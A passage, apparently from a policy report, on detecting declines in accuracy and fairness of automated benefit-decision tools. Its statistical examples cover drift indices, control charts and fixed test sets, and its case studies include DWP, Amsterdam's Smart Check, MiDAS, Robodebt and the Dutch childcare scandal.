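Credit analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. By that convention, 0.17 is worth investigating, but the tool may be more accurate than before. If it is right on 95 percent of layoffs, 80 percent of quits and 85 percent of firings, its overall accuracy rises from 88.5 to 91.1 percent, because more of the claims are now layoffs, which are easier to decide. Accuracy could also fall without a change in the index. After a new presumption of service connection, the tool could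 start getting many veterans' claims wrong, but the index would stay near zero if the same veterans applied with the same records.

The index is most useful for catching faulty data. Suppose that 15 percent of food-assistance households normally report less than $600 a month, and the weekly-income mistake raises that to 60 percent overnight. With two categories, above and below $600, the index would be 0.96, which is high enough that someone should check the form that day.

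For tools that flag cases, Thorn and colleagues recommend tracking the share of flagged cases that turn out to contain an error. If reviewers used to correct two-thirds of flagged cases and now correct half, the tool may need updating. But the share could also fall because caseworkers are making fewer mistakes, and it does not measure errors in cases the tool did not flag.

Thorn and colleagues advise agencies to test the tool periodically against the random quality-control sample, especially after an important policy change or once much of the caseload has turned over. To do this, the agency has to keep the original benefit amount for every flagged case. Otherwise, an error that the tool caught and staff corrected before payment will look like a false alarm.

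### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Agency A, from the earlier example, made 10,000 recommendations, and caseworkers overrode 5 percent of them. Suppose that a year later they have grown used to the tool and override only half as many. The table shows what happens if the tool is as accurate as before and if it has become less accurate.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same tool | Year 2, worse tool |
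| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Corrective overrides | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Mistaken overrides | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Recommendation differs from caseworker's decision | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Final decisions that are right | 91% | 90.5% | 88.5% |

In both versions of Year 2, the gap between the recommendation and the caseworker's decision has halved, but accuracy has fallen because automation bias has grown and caseworkers let more of the tool's mistakes through. A manager could easily report the smaller gap as evidence that the tool has improved.

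The gap also looks the same whether or not the tool has become worse, so the agency should compare reference decisions with both the recommendation and the final decision. If final errors rise while recommendation errors stay level, the change is in how caseworkers use the tool. If recommendation errors rise as well, the agency should check the tool, its data and the rules.

### Retraining on the tool's own mistakes

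The obvious response to drift is to retrain the model on recent decisions. This can make matters worse if the tool influenced those decisions.

Suppose 1,000 workers quit over a pay cut and all are entitled to benefits, but the tool recommends denying every claim. If caseworkers catch 30 percent of the mistakes, the agency's files will contain 300 grants and 700 denials. A new model trained on those files will probably recommend denying such claims. If it recommends denying all of them and the team tests it against the same files, it will appear to be 70 percent accurate even though every recommendation is wrong. If caseworkers catch only 15 percent of the mistakes in the next 1,000 such claims, the files for those claims will contain 850 denials.

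The agency can avoid this by training on decisions that people made without seeing the recommendation. These can come from blind re-examinations or from a small random share of claims that caseworkers decide without the tool, although those claims lose whatever help the tool would have provided. A log of what each caseworker saw lets the agency separate these decisions from the rest.

Tools that detect payment errors have a related problem. Nevada uses a model from the software company SAS to score food-assistance cases each month by how likely they are to contain an error. SAS (2026) says the model will become more precise as it trains on each month's new data, which is plausible if the data include randomly chosen cases. But if investigators check only high-scoring cases, retraining won't teach the model to find the kinds of error it misses.

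### How long a control chart takes

The error rate found in quality reviews goes up and down by chance, so an agency needs a rule for deciding when a rise is worth investigating. A control chart plots the monthly error rate against a limit that the rate would rarely exceed by chance alone.

Suppose specialists review 400 randomly chosen claims a month, and 8 percent of final decisions are normally wrong. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

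0.08 + 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) = 0.121

The limit is an error rate of about 12 percent, so the agency investigates if reviewers find 49 or more errors in a month instead of the expected 32. If nothing has changed, a count that high will occur by chance about once in 40 years.

But the chart is slow to detect a modest decline. If the true error rate rises to 10 percent, reviewers will find an average of 40 errors a month, and the chance of finding at least 49 in any given month is about 8 percent. The agency would wait an average of 12 months for an alarm, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that a year would pass without one. If the agency decides 10,000 claims a month, it would issue about 2,400 additional wrong decisions over those 12 months.

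A cumulative-sum chart detects a decline sooner because it combines results from several months. Each month, the agency adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 36, which is halfway between the 32 errors it expects at an 8 percent error rate and the 40 it would expect at 10 percent. If the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero so that a long good period can't hide a later decline. The agency investigates when the total reaches 20.

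| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 36 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 43 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 41 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 44 | 8 | 21 (alarm) |

No single month comes near the control chart's threshold of 49, but together these months are convincing evidence that the tool is getting worse. If the true rate rises to 10 percent, this chart signals after about five and a half months on average, which would reduce the additional wrong decisions to about 1,100. It gives false alarms less than once in 30 years.

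The ordinary chart detects a large, sudden failure at least as well as the cumulative chart. If the error rate doubled to 16 percent, the ordinary chart would almost certainly signal in the first month, while the cumulative chart would have roughly an 88 percent chance of doing so. An agency can run both charts on the same reviews.

These waiting times assume that the error rate jumps at once and stays there, that the running total starts at zero, that errors in different claims are independent, and that reviewers finish within the month and apply the same standard throughout.

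The baseline also has to be accurate. An 8 percent rate estimated from a single month of 400 reviews has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the change the agency is looking for. A year of reviews reduces the margin to 0.8 points. If the agency reviews overridden claims more heavily than accepted ones, it has to calculate the limits from the weighted estimate instead of a raw count of errors.

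An agency shouldn't expect its statewide payment error rate to show promptly that a tool has started to do harm, because researchers couldn't tell whether a tool in Minnesota had helped after nearly four years. The state used the tool to flag risky food-assistance cases from January 2016 until about the end of 2019. Thorn and colleagues had decided in advance that eight consecutive quarters with an error rate below the median would be a sign of success, but they found only three. They then compared Minnesota with six agencies that had no tool, and estimated that the tool had lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points. They caution against treating that estimate as a real effect, because they had only one state with a tool and five quarters of data up to its introduction, and because further checks suggested bias.

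### Late results and small groups

If quality reviews take three months, every waiting time above gets three months longer. Late results can also create a false trend. Suppose the agency denies 1,000 claims each month, and 40 of the denials are eventually reversed on appeal. In June, it may know about 35 reversals of January denials but only five of April denials. A chart of these numbers would show rapid improvement even though nothing had changed. To avoid this, the agency should count only reversals made within a fixed period after each decision, such as 90 days, and leave out months for which that period has not yet ended.

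When an agency has no right answers to check against, it can sometimes estimate accuracy from the tool's own confidence levels. If a calibrated tool makes 1,000 recommendations with an average confidence of 92 percent, about 920 should be right. A fall in average confidence can be an early warning that harder claims are arriving. But this works only while the confidence levels remain calibrated. A tool that hasn't been updated for a new presumption will report the same confidence as it did the day before, so the method can miss a drop in accuracy when the agency most needs to detect it.

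Small groups of claimants are harder to monitor. Suppose 20 of the 400 reviewed claims each month come from people who applied in a language other than English. At an 8 percent error rate, reviewers would find one or two errors among them. With the alarm limit set at three standard deviations, it would take six errors to trigger an alarm. Even if the group's error rate doubled to 16 percent, the chance of an alarm would be only about 9 percent a month.

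Thorn and colleagues give a made-up example of a tool that catches eight of 38 payment errors in households with children and none of 12 in households without. This apparently serious difference could be due to chance, because a tool that caught 21 percent of errors in both groups would still miss all 12 about 6 percent of the time. Thorn and colleagues also rightly warn that a test showing no significant difference doesn't prove that a tool works equally well for everyone.

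An agency can review more claims from small groups, combine several months of data, or use a cumulative chart for each group, but more charts mean more false alarms. With 50 groups of 20 claims a month and the same limit for each, the agency would get a false alarm about every five months even if nothing changed. After an alarm, it can re-examine another batch of claims from that group before drawing a conclusion. Raising every limit until the alarms stop would make a real problem in a small group almost impossible to detect.

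### Running the same claims again

An agency can test whether an update has damaged a tool without waiting for new outcomes. It can keep a fixed set of old claims with agreed reference decisions and run them through the tool before and after every change to a rule or model. Because the claims are the same, any difference in the results comes from the software.

A new version can have a higher total score and still get claims wrong that the old version got right. Suppose the old version is right on 276 of 300 test claims and the new one on 279. The new version may have corrected 15 mistakes and introduced 12 others. If most of the 12 involve handwritten medical records, the agency should probably delay the update even though average accuracy has gone up. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the agency should run each claim several times.

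When the law changes, the agency has to update the reference decisions first. A new presumption of service connection might change the right answer for 20 of the 300 claims. The old tool should then fail most of those 20, and the updated tool should pass them. If the old tool still passes everything, the test set doesn't cover the new rule. This test could reveal faults like the VA's late updates to its pension automation, described earlier, on the day a rule takes effect.

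Even a simple tool needs such a test. Thorn and colleagues report that Rhode Island discovered, while piloting its food-assistance tool, that a contractor had programmed it to flag every case whose status was "no further actions required". A few test cases with that status would have exposed the mistake in minutes.

Running the fixed set of claims every month also makes sense, because a vendor may change a model without telling the agency. The agency should withhold the claims and their answers from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the tool to pass them. The agency can't use the fixed set to detect changes in the claims the public submits, so it still needs the random sample of new claims. It should add recent claims to the set from time to time and keep the old ones, so that it can still compare versions of the tool.

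### Food-assistance error tools in the states

Several states are adopting AI to find food-assistance errors, most of them before payment. The new cost-sharing rule described earlier gives them a strong financial incentive. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI to* (2026) reports that Florida, with an error rate of 12.97 percent, could owe $1 billion.

| State | What it is doing | Figures made public |
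| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | An AI case reader flags discrepancies before approval | 17,500 reviews in three months; more than $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | SAS software scores cases each month by risk of error | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found in the first two months |
| West Virginia | Spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS software | None yet; full operation expected by early 2027 |
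| Florida | Budgeted $4 million for machine learning on eligibility decisions | None yet; the state had until September 1 to find a vendor |

The Michigan and Nevada figures are counts and dollar amounts, which don't show how accurate the tools are. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool wrongly flags a case, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on a Proof News investigation.

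The number of cases behind Michigan's dollar figure is unclear. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would be about $9 per case. But in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the official who gave the figure to state senators ties it to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 per case. The errors were also only "potential" errors, and neither source gives the number that caseworkers confirmed.

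Michigan says eligibility staff make every decision and use the tool to flag discrepancies, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about* (2026). This limits the harm from a false flag, but the flag can still delay a payment or lead a hurried caseworker to find fault with a sound application.

Nevada told Proof News that its system had not caused any wrongful denials or delays. The state would have to examine denied and delayed cases to establish that, because finding overpayments does not reveal either problem. The $130,000 figure also excludes underpayments. Wisconsin publishes better figures for its older, rules-based tool, which flagged 18,109 cases between April 2022 and December 2024. Reviewers found at least one error in 25 percent of those cases, although some errors, such as a typo in an address, did not affect payment. The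 state estimates that the reviews prevented about $400,000 in overpayments and $300,000 in underpayments.

The best published evidence on accuracy covers older checklists and simple rules. Thorn and colleagues applied three states' criteria to cases that predated each tool and that quality reviewers had already checked for payment errors. The percentages below are calculated from their case counts.

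| State | Cases flagged | Errors caught | Flagged cases with an error | Unflagged cases with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kansas | 6% | 16% | 23% | 8% |
| Missouri | 18% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| Rhode Island | 90% | 86% | 46% | 67% |

The Kansas and Missouri tools missed most errors, but the cases they flagged were much more likely than unflagged cases to contain one. Rhode Island's tool caught 86 percent of errors, but it flagged 90 percent of cases, and choosing the same number at random would have caught about 90 percent of errors. I therefore disagree with Thorn and colleagues, who consider it more likely than the other two to improve the state's error rate. Only 95 cases went unflagged, and the data did not identify rental income, one of the tool's six criteria, but these limitations probably don't explain the poor result. The state should have compared the tool with random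 selection before asking supervisors to review the cases it flagged.

None of these results carries over to the new AI tools. Only one of the 15 agencies with a tool in the 2024 survey had used machine learning to develop it. But agencies could run the same test on the new tools, because every state already has quality-control cases with known errors.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) requires states to get approval before they use machine learning or software that flags cases for additional review. In its request, the state must summarize how it will monitor the technology's "ongoing accuracy and equity". The memorandum doesn't set a sample size or an error limit, or require states to publish the results.

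The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) asks the state for any such request, along with test results, audit logs and error rates for applicants with limited English. The group sent it in July, about four months after an official described the tool to the state senate. Publishing these documents before a tool goes into use would be easy and would let outsiders judge whether the state can detect a decline in the tool's performance.

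Amanda Renteria, head of the nonprofit Code for America, suggests trying new tools in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). A statewide drop would be hard to interpret in a state like Michigan, where new work rules have already pushed many people out of the program. But if Michigan had introduced its tool in a randomly chosen half of its counties, a larger drop in those counties would have been good evidence that the tool was responsible, because the work rules would have been the same in both halves.

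## How is harm to claimants found, and what should follow?

An agency that detects a fall in accuracy still has to find out which claimants the errors have hurt, and how badly. Average accuracy can't show this, because it gives a $20 overpayment that the agency writes off the same weight as a denial that leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

### Why an average hides harm

A wrongful denial takes away income immediately. An overpayment does harm later, when the agency demands the money back, perhaps a year after the family spent it. A fraud flag on an honest claim can lead to a review that finds nothing, and many accuracy statistics don't count that as an error.

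Such a review can still harm the claimant. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled British woman says officials "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim, although they knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. We can't tell from one account how common this is, but it is a good reason to count unnecessary reviews.

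The total amount of money lost doesn't show how the losses are divided among claimants either. The total is $5,000 whether fifty people lose $100 each or one person loses $5,000.

Errors can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. To find out, an agency has to calculate error rates separately for each group:

Wrongful-denial rate = eligible claimants whom the agency refused ÷ all eligible claimants

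False-positive rate = correct claims that the tool flagged ÷ all correct claims

The wrongful-denial rate suits tools that recommend a decision, and the false-positive rate suits tools that pick claims for review.

Suppose an agency replaces one tool with another. Of every 10,000 claims, 9,000 are in English and 1,000 are in another language. In both groups, 80 percent of claimants are eligible.

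| | Old tool | New tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied in English: wrongly denied, of 7,200 eligible | 360 (5%) | 180 (2.5%) |
| Applied in another language: wrongly denied, of 800 eligible | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Wrongly granted, both groups | 600 | 440 |
| Final decisions that are right | 90% | 93% |

The wrongful-denial rate has doubled among people who applied in another language. A manager who looked only at the totals would have no reason to suspect this, because overall accuracy has risen by three points and wrongful denials have fallen from 400 to 260.

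The error rate also depends on the denominator. If the agency denies 240 claims in the smaller group under the new tool, including the 80 it should have granted, a third of its denials are wrong, but the wrongful-denial rate among eligible claimants is 10 percent. The unemployment figures described earlier are shares of denials, so they aren't comparable with a rate based on eligible claimants.

To calculate these rates, the agency needs reference decisions for grants as well as denials. It also needs to know which group each claimant belongs to, but it often lacks this information.

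### The trial in Britain

In November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low or no earnings. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps select existing claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. DWP says its own employees, not the model, will always decide whether to change or stop a payment.

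Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected. IBTimes UK reports no threshold for when it would do so. DWP also says it has to keep some of the selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system. That is a reasonable ground for withholding those criteria, but not the error rates.

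The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error, so many people go through an intrusive review for nothing. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports 1,149,940 reviews between 2022 and March 2025. Of these, 243,600, also 21 percent, found something incorrect, and about 906,000 found nothing wrong.

The 21 percent figure comes from reviews done before the trial, so it doesn't measure the new model's success rate. At that time, DWP chose cases with a system that used automation and data matching, according to the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. The figure also includes claims that DWP was underpaying, so some of these reviews should have gained the claimant money.

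DWP had expected about 30 percent of reviewed claims to be incorrect, CPAG reports, but the share fell from 32 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the third. Yet the program saved £581 million over three years, 11 percent more than DWP expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The savings estimate partly depends on an assumption about how long each overpayment would have continued undetected.

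The best argument for the model is that it could reduce the number of people reviewed. In the year to March 2025, DWP carried out 923,630 reviews and found 187,800 incorrect claims. If a model raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20 to 30 percent, DWP could find as many incorrect claims with about 626,000 reviews, and nearly 300,000 fewer people would be reviewed. To test this, DWP could choose some cases with the model, some with its present method and some at random, and publish what reviewers found in each set. It should report the results by claimant group, because reviews could fall overall but rise for some groups.

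Interviews with claimants can show what a review is like, which counts of reviews don't, and can reveal harms that an agency's database has no field for. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review, though that is too few to measure how common each harm is.

Parliament has had difficulty getting figures on AI referrals. In October 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals proved right, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (a trait such as age, race or disability that equality law covers). According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the answer was that DWP doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Read narrowly, that is compatible with using a model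 that selects claims for a review and an older model that refers requests for money to staff. The answer gave none of the rates he asked for, although DWP had published some for the older model in July 2025.

### DWP's fairness figures for its earlier model

The older model screens requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for while they wait for their first regular payment. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests made in the year to March 2025.

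Some of the safeguards are good. Staff receive requests that the model rated high risk, mixed with randomly chosen requests that it rated low risk. They see no score and aren't told that a model made the referral, so they can't simply defer to it. The random requests also let DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses. DWP calculates that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection would.

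The assessment compares how often the model refers people in each group and how often those referrals are correct, meaning that the employee refused the advance. A value of 1 means that the group fared the same as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
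| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good when both values are on the same side of 1. By that test, it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" and kept using the model.

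That test can miss unequal harm. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from single claimants, and half of those referrals are right, so 50 are wrong. It would then refer 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, and only 12 percent of those referrals would be right, so 73 would be wrong. DWP counts this as a good outcome, even though couples would be wrongly referred more often than single claimants. With the same relative values, this would be true whenever more than about a fifth of single claimants' referrals were right. The published tables give only relative values, so outsiders can't check whether the actual share is that high.

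Staff found referrals of UK and non-UK nationals about equally accurate, which is some evidence that the model wasn't flagging non-UK nationals on weaker grounds. But a group referred 2.27 times as often, with the same accuracy, also has more than twice as many wrong referrals per 10,000 requests. When fraud is more common among one group's requests, a model generally can't equalize both the accuracy of its referrals and the burden on honest people. An agency has to choose which matters more, and it isn't clear from DWP's assessment which it chose.

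The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The table supports this for older people and non-UK nationals, but the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than other claimants. On the same assumption as before, it would wrongly refer them about half as often.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, did find statistically significant disparities by disability, as well as by age, marital status and nationality. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and reporting an illness isn't the same as having a disability under equality law. Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could test in 2025, because too few of the people the model referred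 had answered the optional equality questions. These figures therefore don't show whether the model treats people of different races fairly.

The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, took a more favorable view. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that IMA staff saw information from DWP, some of it classified, and were assured that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. This is consistent with the figure of 2.27, because a model can produce different results for different nationalities by using other facts about a claim. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, which is harder to reconcile with the figure unless they fare better than other non-UK nationals.

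Biased decisions by employees could distort DWP's measure of accuracy. If employees were more suspicious of one group, they would refuse more of its requests, and the model's referrals for that group would look more accurate. The model also learns from past decisions on advances, according to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Blind re-examination of some refused and approved requests from each group would help distinguish fraud from employees' suspicion.

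DWP says the harm to honest claimants is small, because the median delay for a referred request that staff approve is one day. Like other averages, a median can hide harm. It could be one day even if a tenth of these claimants waited two weeks, and people ask for an advance because they can't easily wait.

The direct benefit has also been modest. In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's head at the time put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. He argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud. That may well be true, but the other controls would then have prevented most of it.

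These figures are public partly because outsiders pressed for them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and DWP then committed to publishing its analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* recounts. The assessment has faults, but it gives critics something specific to dispute, and few of the agencies discussed so far have published as much.

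### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model to determine which welfare applications needed closer investigation, but could not make one it was willing to use. The model, Smart Check, learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application, according to the city's public register of algorithms. An employee would then check each application that it flagged.

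*Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by Mark, a consultant, reports that the city's model was an "explainable boosting machine", which shows how much each input contributed to a score, and that none of the 15 inputs was a sensitive trait. Early tests still found bias, mainly against migrants and men. To correct this, the city adjusted the weight of past cases in the training data. It then analyzed the bias again by traits such as age and nationality before trying the model on real applications.

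*Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that some biases appeared in the live pilot anyway, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. On Mark's account, therefore, the bias between men and women had reversed.

A correction that works on old applications can fail on new ones if the applicants differ. The historical data may also have had the selective labels problem described earlier. In a short pilot, figures for small groups can vary widely by chance. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the model was inherently biased against women.

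People close to the project disagreed about whether it should have gone that far. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, hoped the model would make the process more efficient and remove bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had advised the city informally. According to Braun, Geiger and Guo in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, he was shocked to learn that the city planned to score every welfare application. He thought the problems with using the model on real people were unfixable.

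De Zwart's objection applies to any scoring of applicants, however accurate. Amsterdam still controlled the risk better than most. It tested for bias before the pilot and again on live applications, and stopped when the results were poor. But caseworkers still have to choose whom to investigate, and the model learned from choices like theirs. To know whether claimants are better off without Smart Check, the city would have to measure caseworkers' errors by the same standard.

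### Three failures with early warnings

In each of the worst known cases of automated harm to claimants, the problem could be detected without subtle statistics, and someone had good evidence of it long before the agency stopped it.

| Case | Technology | Early signal | Who failed to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan unemployment fraud, 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | A surge in fraud findings; successful appeals | The state unemployment agency |
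| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Fixed rule | Legal advice in 2014; tribunal rulings from 2017 | The responsible departments and ministers |
| Dutch childcare benefits, to 2019 | Learned risk model, combined with a harsh repayment law | An internal legal memo and an ombudsman's report in 2017 | The tax authority's managers |

Michigan's system, MiDAS, compared claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent claimants questionnaires, some to online accounts they no longer used, and counted a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. The penalty could reach four times the disputed amount.

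Accounts of MiDAS put the number of people falsely accused of fraud at 20,000, 34,000 or 40,000. The lowest figure comes from the state's review of about 22,000 fraud findings made without staff involvement, 93 percent of which were wrong. The higher figures appear to add people accused in cases that involved staff, and some seem to count every fraud finding, including the correct ones. About 44 percent of the findings that involved staff were also wrong, so human involvement reduced the errors but left far too many.

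Fraud findings rose several-fold once MiDAS was running. The increase could have meant that it was catching fraud the state used to miss or that it was accusing innocent people. Re-examining a hundred files would have settled the question within weeks.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a simpler mistake. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and the government demanded repayment if that average didn't match what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income in the second half. The average would be A$1,000 per fortnight, so the government would claim that the person had hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight of the second half.

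Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts for the same reason, but the government did not challenge those rulings in court, and it did not change the scheme until late 2019. Appeals are a poor measure of how common errors are, but one ruling against a rule that applies to everyone is enough to require a search for everyone else it affected.

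The Dutch case is the only one of the three in which a learned model played a large part. The tax authority used it to select childcare benefit claims for investigation. The model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adapted over time "with no meaningful human oversight", according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Some families were evicted and others broke up.

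The model was only part of the cause. Officials interpreted the law to mean that parents who made a small mistake had to repay everything, so a wrong flag could ruin them financially. In March 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority wrote a memo advising that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set the advice aside, and the public didn't learn of the memo until 2020.

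### Deciding in advance when to stop

Managers who have paid for a tool and defended it in public will find reasons to keep it. Before launch, an agency should therefore write down what would make it stop using the tool, and give someone who didn't buy or build the tool the power to stop its use.

DWP retrains the advances model after a "significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment identifies disparities, according to its transparency record. This rule sets no numerical thresholds, so whoever reads the results decides whether to retrain. It also covers only retraining, and claimants remain exposed to the old model until the new one is ready.

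A more useful set of rules might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and each agency would have to choose its own.

| What reviewers find | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| One wrongful denial with a cause that could repeat, such as a misread form | Staff decide similar claims without the tool, and search for past ones within a week |
| A group's wrongful-denial rate reaches 1.5 times its level before the tool, confirmed in a second sample | Staff decide that group's denials without the tool |
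| The wrongful-denial rate for all claimants exceeds its level before the tool, confirmed in a second sample | The tool stops recommending denials |
| A court or tribunal rules against a rule that the tool applies | The tool stops applying that rule at once |
| No reference decisions for six months | The tool stops until reviews resume |

A court ruling does not need a second sample. Without the last rule, an agency could avoid every threshold by not looking for harm. The new tool in the example at the start of this section would break the second rule, because the rate among people who applied in another language rose from 5 to 10 percent.

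An agency can also keep flagging suspicious claims without automatically suspending payments. According to Big Issue, an official told MPs in January 2024 that DWP used to suspend payments automatically when its software marked them as suspicious, but dropped the policy after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. Staff could still review a suspicious claim while the claimant kept receiving money.

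### Finding the people who never appealed

Stopping the tool protects future claimants but does not help people the tool has already harmed. If the agency waits for them to appeal, it will miss most of them.

For every 10,000 claims in the same example, the new tool led to 80 wrongful denials among people who applied in another language. If one in ten of those people appealed, the agency would hear from eight. If the agency reopened all 240 denials in that group, it could find nearly all 80. At an hour per denial, the review would take one specialist about six weeks.

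Staff can use the log described earlier to find the claims that clearly share the defect and start with those. They should then re-examine a random sample of other denials, and widen the search if the same mistake turns up. People who decide the reopened claims should work from the original documents. Rerunning the repaired tool would be quicker, but it could repeat an error nobody has noticed.

Without a good record, an agency has to search many more cases to find the people it harmed. DWP's flawed guidance, which had nothing to do with AI, led it to record wrongly that 26,000 carers had been overpaid carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. DWP will have to review 200,000 cases to find them, which will take around two years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The committee said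 the problem had persisted because the department lacked coordinated leadership.

The agency should pay the claimant the benefit they missed and refund any penalty or debt payment it collected. It also has to call off debt collectors and delete the fraud finding from its records, because a later caseworker or a new model could otherwise use the finding as evidence against the claimant.

Some losses, such as those from an eviction or a divorce, are hard to value in money. In late 2020, the Dutch government decided to pay each wronged family a flat €30,000 and let those with larger losses apply for more. A flat payment overcompensates some people and makes the worst affected wait for the rest of their compensation, but assessing tens of thousands of families individually before paying anyone would be worse. For routine errors, back pay with interest is usually enough.

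The notice should say that the agency made a mistake, what it will pay and when, and that the claimant doesn't need to apply. It should also explain how to dispute the new decision, which is separate from any legal right to appeal the old one. If the tool's errors affected people who applied in another language, the notice should be in that language.

### When stopping also hurts

Switching off a tool can delay payments to people who were never at risk from its errors. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month and can decide all of them with the tool but only 8,000 without it. After three months of suspension, 6,000 people would be waiting for a decision.

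Going back to the old tool would avoid the delay but harm different people. In the example, the new tool wrongly denies 180 fewer claimants who applied in English than the old tool does, but 40 more who applied in another language. A manager who considered only the total number of wrongful denials would keep the new tool, but that decision would be hard to defend to the 40, particularly once the agency knew about them.

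The agency usually doesn't have to choose between them. It can keep the new tool for everyone outside the smaller group. Within that group, staff can decide, without a recommendation, the 240 claims a month that the agency would otherwise deny. If each claim takes an hour, two additional caseworkers could do this. The tool can still recommend grants to the group, so most eligible people in it wouldn't wait any longer.

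A narrow suspension works only if the agency knows where the defect is. Otherwise, the agency may have to stop all recommended denials and make provisional payments to people who appear eligible while staff catch up on reviews. Some of them will turn out not to qualify. The agency should decide beforehand how much of the money it will try to recover, because demanding it all back would leave honest claimants in debt for the agency's mistake.

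Checking before stopping a claim matters even more when the person already receives the benefit. When the British tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit in an anti-fraud campaign, it wrongly stopped payments to 17,048 of 23,794 parents, according to Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Only a little over 1,100 had proved ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases were unresolved. If HMRC had asked for evidence first, it would have paid some ineligible parents for a few more weeks, but about 17,000 families would have kept their money.

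The harm from suspending a tool therefore depends on what the tool does. If an agency suspends software that helps it grant claims, people may wait longer for money they need, but if the software is used to raise debts or accuse people of fraud, mostly the government waits longer for money it believes it is owed. Michigan and Australia could have paused collection while they checked a sample of cases, and no claimant would have gone without a benefit payment as a result.
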